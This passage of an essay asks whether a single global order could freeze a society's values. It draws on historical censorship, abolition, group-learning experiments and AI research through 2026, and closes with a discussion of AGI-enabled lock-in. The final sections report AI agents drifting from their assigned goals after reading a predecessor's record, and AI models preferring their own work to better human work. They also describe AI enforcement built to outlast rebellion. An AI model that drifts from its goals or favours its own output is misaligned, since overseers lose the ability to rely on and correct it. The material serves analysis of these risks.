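The example of freer countries probably influenced Gorbachev, but he was only one leader. Other evidence on values comes from censorship, the end of the Atlantic slave trade and racial segregation in the United States. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on growth because historians can count books, charities and laws but mostly have to guess what people believed.

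### Mill on custom

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a people stops improving when it loses its individuality. Customs record what earlier people learned from experience, but their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or its lessons may not suit someone in different circumstances. Mill therefore wanted "experiments of living", in which people try different ways of life and others can see how well they work. Where everyone follows the same customs, people have no such experiments to watch and soon cannot imagine living differently.

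China was his warning example. He thought it had started with unusually good customs, taught them to everyone, and given the highest posts to those who learned them best. He believed it had then stood still for thousands of years, and that only foreigners could improve it further. He thought Europe had escaped this because its people, classes and nations were so different. Each wanted to force the others onto its own path, but none succeeded for long, and each eventually accepted something good from the rest.

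Later scholars reject the idea that China stood still for thousands of years. Koyama and Xue (2015), in *The Literary Inquisition*, point out that China could hardly have led the world in science in earlier centuries if its education had always been ossified. Mill's suspicion of the examinations has held up better. Yasheng Huang blames them for the decline of Chinese invention and attributes the stability of Chinese autocracy to them rather than to Confucian values.

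Mill's argument is about diversity, which a world government could in principle allow. But he also worried that dissenters would lose their protectors. When a society has several independent powers, one of them often has a reason to protect people with unpopular opinions. Mill thought this protection was disappearing as public opinion became dominant, and a single global order would remove foreign protectors too. He also noticed that a society can change often and still be uniform, as when fashions in dress change every year but everyone changes together. Frequent changes in a global order's values would therefore not prove that those values responded to argument.

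### Censorship in Italy

In the sixteenth century the Catholic Church began to list books that Catholics must not print or read. The first Roman list, the Index, appeared in 1559. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) estimated its effect on scholarship. They collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and noted which scholars the Church had censored. The table shows the median number of publications per published scholar.

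| | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| France | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany and Austria | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |

The Church mostly censored prominent authors. Among Italian scholars of 1470–1539 whose books it later banned, the median author had nearly 1,200 publications. By 1680–1749 the median was about 170. Blasutto and de la Croix think talented people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for church law.

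Their model divides books into conformist and non-conformist ones. Each generation learns from the books of the last, and printers publish whichever kind is better. A kind that is already common gives readers more chances to find a good example, so its lead tends to grow. If *m* is the share of non-conformist authors in one generation and the Church removes a share *β* of their books, then

*share in the next generation = (1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]*

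In Blasutto and de la Croix's model, the non-conformist share grows without censorship if it starts above 50 percent and shrinks if it starts below. They estimate that the Church removed 18 percent of non-conformist books, which raises this tipping point to 55 percent. Italy's share was about 52 percent, so this fairly mild censorship was enough to reverse the trend. In their simulation, the share falls to 29 percent by 1680–1749 instead of rising to 62 percent.

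Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher without censorship, or between 27 and 59 percent higher in alternative analyses. About half of this effect comes from the move to safer subjects. Because the logarithm rises from 4.2 to 6.0, a typical scholar would have had roughly six times as many publications, enough to put Italy ahead of Britain. That is a lot to attribute to one cause, although they found that falling incomes had only about a quarter of the effect. They also built the tipping point into the model rather than finding it in the data. And a count of publications measures how much scholars produced, not what they valued. The study is relevant to ossification mainly because it describes how unorthodox thought can decline through career choices, even if nobody changes their mind.

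### Places to flee to

Italy's political division limited the censors. A ruler who found them too harsh could protect local authors and printers, and Blasutto and de la Croix give this as one reason the Church could not remove more books. In their formula, removing half of all non-conformist books would move the tipping point to 67 percent of writers, and removing 90 percent would move it to 91 percent. A world government that no other ruler could obstruct might therefore reverse a movement that most writers had already joined.

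*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) compares the printing of banned authors with that of others before and after a ban. After the University of Paris issued its list in 1544, printing of the banned authors fell by more than two thirds relative to the rest. Printers farther from the source of a ban obeyed it less. *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2022) uses famous Germans' places of birth and death to trace where they moved, and finds that cities that defied the bans attracted more of them. This fits the idea that thinkers fled to freer places, but cities that were already thriving may have been the ones confident enough to defy the Church.

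Refuges can close. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, reports that Venice hardly censored its printers until 1547, when a sudden shift in the European balance of power changed its relationship with the pope.

Scholars in Qing China had no such refuge. Between 1661 and 1788 the emperors punished people for writings that seemed disloyal, in what historians call literary inquisitions. *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama, 2019) studies 86 cases. The choice of victims was partly arbitrary. One man got into trouble for a line about a "clear wind" that could not read but turned the pages of his book, because the word for "clear" was also the name of the dynasty. Another man was accused over the same phrase, but the emperor spared him at the last moment because poets used it so often.

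This arbitrariness makes it easier to isolate the effect of persecution. Xue and Koyama compared prefectures before and after their first case with similar prefectures that had not had one. The number of local charities fell by an average of 38 percent in the affected prefectures. The gap widened for four decades and was still there in the early twentieth century. Today people in these places trust others less and are more apathetic about politics, though the revolution and civil war in between make it harder to attribute this to persecution. In a 2015 draft, which a later paper replaced, Xue and Koyama found that literacy among people born at the end of the dynasty was 2 to 4 percentage points lower where there had been an inquisition.

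Koyama and Xue note that Rousseau, like Descartes before him, could escape abroad, while a Chinese scholar who offended the emperor had to submit. Zhu Fangdan, a popular doctor, taught that people think with the brain and not the heart. The Kangxi emperor saw him as a threat and had him executed along with his students. Neither study measures how much a refuge would have helped, because no prefecture had one. But both are evidence against the hope that rulers without strong foreign rivals will leave thinkers alone. The Qing were Manchu conquerors who persecuted their Chinese subjects because they feared them.

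### Hidden opinions

The loss of trust matters because people who are afraid to talk to their neighbours cannot find out that the neighbours agree with them. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's views under social or political pressure. According to Koyama and Xue's summary of his work, this can make a regime seem more popular than it is.

Suppose all ten people in a village privately oppose an official doctrine. The first will criticise it whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak up once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first person speaks, and the doctrine seems to have 90 percent support. Now suppose the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one other critic. The second speaks, then the third, and soon all ten have, although nobody's opinion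 of the doctrine has changed and no foreigner was involved.

Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Outsiders played a part in those revolutions, since Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not intervene. But the mechanism needs only a small change in someone's courage, so even without outsiders, a global order's values could seem fixed for decades and then change within weeks.

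A cascade does require people who privately disagree. The Italian study suggests that censorship can reduce their number over several generations, and Mill feared that people would eventually be unable to imagine alternatives. If that happened, nobody would join the few critics who spoke out. Neither an observer nor the rulers could easily distinguish such a society from the village. A cascade can also spread intolerance, if people have been hiding hatred instead of dissent.

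### Ending the slave trade

British opinion on the Atlantic slave trade changed quickly too, although Britons could criticise it openly. Abolition was an eccentric position until the 1780s, when it won a mass following in Britain and the United States, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*. Many people had been horrified by the trade before then but had done nothing about it, according to an interview in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. Opinion changed partly because people became more willing to act on values they already had.

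No rival pushed Britain into abolition. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 anyway, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in the colonies. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), mainly credit Protestant Dissenters, who saw the slave trade as one of many corruptions in English society. Persuasion from abroad played almost no part, but domestic politics mattered because at several points a mainstream faction needed the activists' support and adopted their cause to get it.

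Rivals made this reform expensive for Britain. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the country lost about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, along with some 5,000 lives. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of that. Most of the rest is lost trade, so the total depends heavily on how much trade Britain would otherwise have had. Slave economies elsewhere expanded, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15 percent by 1850. Under a worldwide ban, no competitor could have profited from Britain's decision.

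Independent states also gave slave traders a refuge. When one country banned the trade, ships switched to another country's flag. France and the United States suspected that Britain was searching ships to control the seas, and French anger forced Britain to suspend a search agreement in 1845. British patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). But between 1811 and 1850, traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic every decade. The large fall in the trade came after Brazil, the biggest remaining market, outlawed it in 1850, the year of a short war with Britain.

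British pressure clearly changed Brazilian policy. Its effect on Brazilian values is less clear, since Brazil kept slavery itself until 1888. The campaign worked partly because Britain was much stronger than Brazil, so it resembled a global order enforcing a rule. A world government that opposed the slave trade could probably have ended it much sooner. But a world government formed in 1750 would almost certainly have permitted the trade, and abolitionists would have had to win over the rulers of the whole world instead of just the British Parliament.

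### Segregation and the Cold War

Competition with the Soviet Union pushed the United States toward moral reform. In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), the legal historian Mary Dudziak used State Department records to show that officials saw racial segregation as a serious foreign policy problem. Newspapers around the world reported discrimination against black Americans and visiting nonwhite diplomats. The Soviet Union exploited these stories as it competed with the United States for influence in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

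In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Supreme Court later ruled against segregated public schools. In the brief, the department asked the Court to consider segregation in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny". The State Department publicised the 1954 ruling in Eastern Europe and China.

Dudziak did not claim that the Cold War was the only cause. Some officials sincerely believed in racial equality, and President Truman needed black votes. She also concedes in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), in a passage SuperSummary quotes, that there is no direct evidence the justices discussed foreign policy when they decided the case. De Gruyter Brill's summary of the book adds that a better reputation abroad did not always require real change at home. Soviet criticism hurt partly because Americans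 already claimed to believe in equality, so it gave the government a reason to live up to that value more than it gave Americans a new value.

The same rivalry made Americans less tolerant of other views. Schoolteachers and government workers lost their jobs for "anti-American" activity, according to Emory University. The Supreme Court upheld several loyalty oaths. In 1951 Truman made it easier to dismiss employees as disloyal, and the government reinvestigated 565 people it had already cleared. Segregationists also used the Cold War, calling integration a communist project.

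The Catholic Church had also become less open to new ideas under decades of competition from Protestantism. In 1533 Pope Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun and liked it, but by 1616 the Church had declared the theory heretical. Blasutto and de la Croix present this reversal as the clearest sign of the Church's changed attitude.

In these few cases, rivalry helped when the rival exposed a society's failure to live up to values it already professed. It did harm when dissenters seemed to be on the rival's side. A global order would have no foreign critic to embarrass it. But its dissenters would also have no foreign power to serve, which might make its rulers more tolerant, unless they feared their own subjects as much as the Qing did.

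### What would count as improvement?

Nearly everyone now thinks that ending the slave trade and school segregation made the world better. Philosophers disagree about what this means, and the answer affects how bad it would be for a global order to lock in its values.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, abolition corrected a mistake, much as astronomers corrected a mistake about the Sun. Locking in a society's values would then preserve its remaining mistakes, and every past society seems to have made serious ones. But realists who were sure they had found the truth, as the papal censors were, might want to lock it in.

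Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Some count a change in values as an improvement if people would endorse it after learning more and thinking more carefully. They would regret fixed values if people would otherwise have changed their minds, even if they would not all have agreed in the end. Others judge only by the values they hold now. They have little reason to want those values to change, so their main worry would be that somebody else's values became permanent.

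Mill objected to fixed values for a reason that does not depend on this dispute. He thought people who follow a good custom merely because it is the custom never exercise their own judgement, and are worse off for it. This would be a poor reason to let anyone bring back slavery. A permanent worldwide ban would take away little of what Mill valued, provided everyone remained free to argue about why the ban was right.

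## Experiments on divided groups, and evidence from current AI systems

Mill and Mokyr thought that people learn more when separate societies try different things. Nobody can test this by rerunning European history under one government, but researchers can give several groups the same problem and vary only who sees whose work. AI offers a different kind of evidence, because people worldwide now consult the same few models, much as the subjects of a global order might.

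### Copying too soon

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six people to invent a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had 72 tries at mixing three ingredients, and saw after each try how well the mixture worked. A few mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, which made better mixtures possible. Discoveries ran along two lines, A and B. Players could go from A1 to A2 to A3, and likewise along the B line, but they needed both A3 and B3 to take the next step on either line.

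In the fully connected groups, all six players saw one another's mixtures after every try. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's mixtures, but from the 36th try onwards a player occasionally visited another pair.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups that made it | Partly connected groups that made it |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
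| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students played, which makes 24 groups. The percentages fit twelve groups of each kind, so seven groups, all partly connected, found both ingredients. If the connections made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 440 experiments.

The connected groups failed because their members copied success quickly. Players took up a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery almost 70 percent of the time. This put the fully connected groups ahead at first, but their remedies stopped improving by the 35th try on average. By then everyone was working on the same line of remedies, and starting on the other would have meant accepting worse ones for a while.

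Separate pairs gave a group more than one chance to start differently. If each pair is equally likely to begin on either line, the chance that *k* pairs do not all choose the same one is

*1 − (½)ᵏ⁻¹*

or 75 percent for three pairs. In three of the twelve partly connected groups, all the pairs did end up on one line and had nothing to combine. Two other groups started on both lines, but then visitors brought news of a better remedy and everyone switched to it. So the same visits that let seven groups combine their discoveries cost these two groups their variety.

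Derex and Boyd built the task so that the best remedies required both lines. The experiment therefore cannot show how often real inventions depend on combining separate traditions, though some do, such as the bench vise, which combines a screw with a lever. Copying was also effortless in the game, whereas a small, isolated community can lose a skill when the few people who have it die. Derex and Boyd expected an intermediate amount of contact to work best outside the laboratory. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) likewise concluded in *Divide and conquer* that an intermediate level of population fragmentation is best, which matches Mokyr's view of how divided Europe should be.

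### When fast communication wins

David Lazer and Allan Friedman had made a similar argument in 2007 with a computer simulation. They treated possible solutions to a problem as places on a landscape, with better solutions higher up. Easy problems have a single peak, but hard ones have many peaks of different heights, so someone who only moves uphill can get stuck on a low one. Each simulated person copied their neighbours' best solution if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change and kept it if it helped. On hard problems, groups in which everyone could see everyone else's solution did better at first but worse in the long run, because they all converged on the first good solution anyone found.

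Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this on real people in 2012 and got the opposite result. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, they ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a map with many peaks for the most rewarding spot, and the better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the map. Mason and Watts's players could jump from any point to any other, so one lucky guess could always take a group from a low peak to a higher one. In the remedy game, players had to make the earlier discoveries before they could make the later ones.

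Technology mostly resembles the remedy game, since the jet engine depended on inventions that came after the water wheel. But some problems resemble the map, such as finding a new use for an existing drug. Doctors can test the drug on any disease next, and they lose little by learning others' findings immediately.

A group's success also depends on how its members learn from one another. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* reports that well-connected groups do better when members adopt the most common solution, and sparse networks do better when members copy the best performer. Adopting the most common solution is slower because several people must take up a new idea before it spreads, and this delay protects variety much as separation does. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups often do worse than people working alone if their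 members only copy one another. Dense networks do best if members mainly work together on new solutions instead.

The kind of search also matters. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, arranged 16-person groups into different networks and found that tight clusters helped people gather more varied information but made their theories less varied. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, found that teams that interacted more were better at refining their work, while teams that interacted less were better at innovating, although the effects were modest. Teams that spread coordination among their members also did better across 34 tasks.

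Fast communication therefore works better than separation when people are improving something they already have, when they can easily start again elsewhere, or when time is short. Separation works better when discoveries build on one another and people tend to copy whoever is ahead. Derex and Boyd point out that separation helps only if groups invent faster than news travels between them, because otherwise the first success reaches everyone before anybody has found an alternative. A global order with instant communication and no borders would risk this in any field where invention is slow.

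These experiments are better evidence for the benefits of division than for those of rivalry. The pairs in the remedy game never fought, taxed or threatened one another, and each player only wanted a high score. A global order could get the same benefit from regions or laboratories that worked apart and met occasionally. The experiments did not test the dangers that Olson, Mokyr, and Acemoglu and Robinson described, because no player could ban a mixture, profit from an old one or lose power to a new one. They also lasted for dozens of tries, not generations. They do show that a group can stop improving even if everyone in it wants progress and nobody blocks it.

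### A feedback loop between people and AI

AI models may now spread opinions between people who never meet. A model learns opinions from what people write and repeats them to its users, whose later writing is used to train the next model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this loop could make false beliefs dominant and hard to dislodge across a whole population, which they call lock-in, because people would take the model's agreement as independent support for views it had learned from them. Under their hypothesis, this could happen without anyone intending it, unlike lock-in by a ruler who chooses an AI's values.

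In their mathematical model, *n* people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking new measurements, which are imperfect but right on average. Each person tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI weights each report by *λ₁*, combines the reports and announces the result, which each person weights by *λ₂*. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it.

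Suppose one person becomes more confident by one unit. The AI's confidence rises by *λ₁*, and each person who listens to the AI then gains *λ₁λ₂*. Added up over everyone, one unit of confidence has come back as

*n × λ₁ × λ₂*

without any new evidence. If this number is below 1, the echo dies away and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows with every round until new measurements hardly count. With 100 people, the tipping point comes when both weights are 0.1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the number set at 1.1, and the group settled on a false value in all of them.

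A "false" belief here can be only slightly wrong, because the group settles on something like an average of everyone's early measurements, and individual errors mostly cancel out in a large population. The result would be much worse if people started with a shared mistake, such as a widespread belief that slavery is acceptable, because the loop would then prevent later evidence from correcting it. The population needed for lock-in is also uncertain. With a billion users and fixed weights, almost any amount of trust would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight when it is one of many. If the AI's weight on each user shrinks in proportion to the number of users, a larger population does not bring the group closer to lock-in.

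Qiu and colleagues then simulated conversations. A hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played members of the public, and another copy played an expert who learned its opinions from them. They discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. Opinions started out divided and ended up near one extreme on every topic. But copies of one model may agree with each other more readily than people do. They also had instructions about how far to trust the expert, and they received no new facts.

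In the third part of the study, Qiu and colleagues used records of nearly 840,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with older versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version replaced an old one, since most other influences would change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates they could test.

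The overall trends were less consistent. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. A new version can also change what people use a chatbot for, which would alter their messages without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred and call for experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

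Even a proven feedback loop between an AI and its users would not be enough to freeze a society's values. People also learn from their own lives, argue with each other and check facts, and an AI can learn from sources other than its users' opinions. A single global order could weaken these sources of correction if everyone depended on one model. Several independently trained models might make different mistakes, and people could notice where they disagreed, but only if the models really were different.

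### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. They put 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

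Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity scores of unrelated answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point, though they now say this is not a proper baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that contained different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models therefore converge, but less than the first comparison implied.

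Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80 percent compared time to a river, as did 90 percent of the answers Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The rest compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and dozens of other things. Answers about time were among the least varied of those for the twelve subjects they tried.

No one knows whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of them and did not use them. If this becomes common, it will be hard to find out what people would have written without AI.

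Variety also depends on the instructions a model receives. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected imagery or told the model to avoid the usual answer, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not reliably increase. An AI company can add such instructions for all its users at once, so the only AI provider in a global order could widen or narrow the range of what people read with very little effort.

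Another of Jiang and colleagues' findings may matter more for values. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and compared the ratings with scores from the AI systems that developers use to judge answers during training. The AI scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. Training could therefore teach a model to prefer one answer where people see several good ones, and to drop answers that a minority likes best. But they did not test whether this happens, and unoriginal metaphors are weak evidence that moral values would stop changing. Neither their study nor its critics measured whether reading similar answers makes people think alike.

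### AI's record in research

Science offers a harder test, because researchers can check whether an idea works. Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in Nature in 2026 that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, while the range of topics scientists study narrows. AI is most useful where data is already plentiful, so it draws people towards established questions. The fully connected groups show the same pattern, in which each person gains by following success and the group loses variety. But scientists who choose AI may differ from those who don't, and a narrower range of topics does not by itself mean fewer discoveries.

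Mathematics in 2026 is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI brings stagnation. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem, on 20 November.

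The results are also broad. In October OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculated in *On mass-produced math* that only 21 percent were counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single exception. They estimated very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. At that price, a global order could pay for a great deal of research.

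Some of these solutions came from combining old ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote that he recognised one of his own techniques in two of them. The technique replaces a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a few unexpected places, but he wrote that the two problems OpenAI's model solved with it "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The players in the connected groups never managed to combine ideas like this. One model that has read all of mathematics can combine work that separate groups of people developed, so it may not need a visitor from another group.

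However, the model drew those separate lines of research from generations of mathematicians in many countries. Six months of success cannot show whether new lines will keep appearing once most mathematicians work with the same few models. The fully connected groups were also ahead for the first half of the remedy game.

AI models did less well on everyday work at Epoch AI, a research organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. If AI systems both did the research and judged it, this preference could keep better ideas out even without a censor or a lobby.

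These weaknesses may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's grading scale in October. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent. The tasks also come from one organisation, so they are a small sample of research.

The difference between Epoch's tasks and the mathematics probably comes from who chooses the question. People had already stated the open problems and agreed that they mattered, and a proof is either right or wrong. In Epoch's tasks, the models had to decide what was worth trying and what the results meant. So AI can speed up the search for answers to existing questions, but it is less clear whether it would keep finding new ones. Values differ even more from mathematics, because no proof checker can settle a moral argument.

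A discovery also has to reach the people who could use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understand the ideas could do new things with them. Some mathematicians did not want the help, and a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The group could not stop OpenAI, but under a global order, a single licensing board that agreed with it could halt such work everywhere.

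All this progress came during intense competition. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. OpenAI led in mathematics and Anthropic in software. By late November both companies had released newer models, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared these with new ones from Google and Chinese companies. Meanwhile, the US government was restricting China's access to chips. A laboratory with no competitors might have kept its best model to itself, or never spent the money to train it.

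Rivalry between firms and rivalry between states are hard to separate here. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, which means much of the AI race took place under one government. A global order could in principle allow the same kind of competition. But American officials tolerated the race, and investors funded it, partly because they feared China would win.

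## Would AI remove the forces that changed past orders?

Every past order depended on people who grew old, changed their minds and sometimes refused to obey. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could end this dependence. They think AGI would make it possible to store almost any set of values without loss and to build an institution that pursued them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Their argument requires only human-level AI, not superintelligence.

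No government has lasted more than a tiny fraction of that time. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AGI might remove the causes of past upheavals, and they discuss four of these causes.

### Why past governments fell

Foreign states ended many governments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also change a government by example, as Caplan thinks they did in the Soviet Union. A single global order would, by definition, have no foreign states to conquer it or influence it by example, whether or not it used AI.

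Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thought this was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power in some other way before old age removes them. Stalin and Mao were secure enough to die in office, and only then could others change course. A world ruler with loyal machines would, like Stalin, be more secure than the average dictator.

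AI systems would not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill adds that whoever designs new minds can choose their values. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, choosing the next generation's values could stop that improvement even without a dictator.

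New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end once nothing important was left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues think they would stop mattering sooner, because no invention would let a powerless group defeat a coalition with unlimited loyal AI. But their argument covers only changes that come through force or faster growth. Printing also spread Protestantism to princes, and a new medium could change a world ruler's values in the same way. The founding values would survive that only if the founders had told the AI to enforce them against later rulers too.

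The remaining cause is rebellion. Some revolts succeed because soldiers and police join in or stand aside. Replacing them with machines that never did either would remove this possibility, and a government with a large enough advantage in strength would also defeat revolts that its security forces opposed. In 1989, East European governments gave way after people discovered that their neighbours shared their opposition, but an AI police force could keep a government in power even after such a discovery.

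### Storing values exactly

Writing preserves values poorly because it leaves so much out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never saw. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead, either copies of human brains or AI systems that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. Later officials could then ask the stored minds about new cases.

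Computers can protect such a file from damage by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In* in 2022, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage this would take over a billion years. Finnveden worked out an example for a petabyte (a million gigabytes). He assumed that each bit in ordinary computer memory has a daily chance *p* of flipping, about 1.5 in 100 billion. He also assumed that the computer resets every bit to the majority value once a day, so a bit is lost only if most of its copies flip on the same day. The daily chance of that is about *3p²* with three copies and *10p³* with five.

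| Copies of each bit | One petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only 0.4% of the bits have never flipped |
| 3 | About two million errors |
| 5 | 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Keeping a copy of the five petabytes at each of five sites, in case of fires and earthquakes, brings the total to 25 times the size of the original data. Storing all of a civilisation's data this way would be expensive, but storing the minds of a few decision-makers would be cheap.

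The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that somebody keeps replacing worn-out machines. Keeping many copies does not protect against an attacker who alters all of them at once.

### Keeping the staff loyal

An AI's behaviour can change even if its stored file stays intact. An AI that governs must learn new facts and adapt to new problems, and error correction does not prevent the changes that come from learning. Learning could alter the AI's goals unless they are separate from the rest of its thinking. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience alters, and AGI's values may be similar. The meaning of a goal can also become unclear. An AI instructed to preserve democracy might one day have to decide whether a million copies of one digital mind get a million votes.

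Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking experienced systems against fresh copies of the original. For an important decision, the institution would start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their judgements. It would frequently reset AIs that do routine jobs. AIs that do research could not be reset as often because they need to think about a problem for a long time, so copies that had spent less time on it would have to approve each new idea. MacAskill compares consulting copies of the original to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

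Majority votes work well against random mistakes. If each copy of an AI has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a case, independently of the others, a majority of nine copies will be wrong about once in 30,000 cases. But the vote is no better than a single copy's judgment if all nine have the same flaw.

In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, the computer scientist Wei Dai imagined a civilisation devoted to producing pleasure, in which an AI finds a convincing but mistaken argument for a more efficient way to produce it. The other AIs reason in the same way, so they accept the argument too, and the civilisation ends up producing something other than pleasure. Finnveden answered that an order could guard against this by barring all its AIs from doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he thought this a bad idea.

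Drift already affects AI agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but when given the record of a weaker agent that had strayed from it, they often strayed too and failed to correct course. A fresh copy that takes over a predecessor's files could make the same mistake, so an institution would have to control what its fresh copies read.

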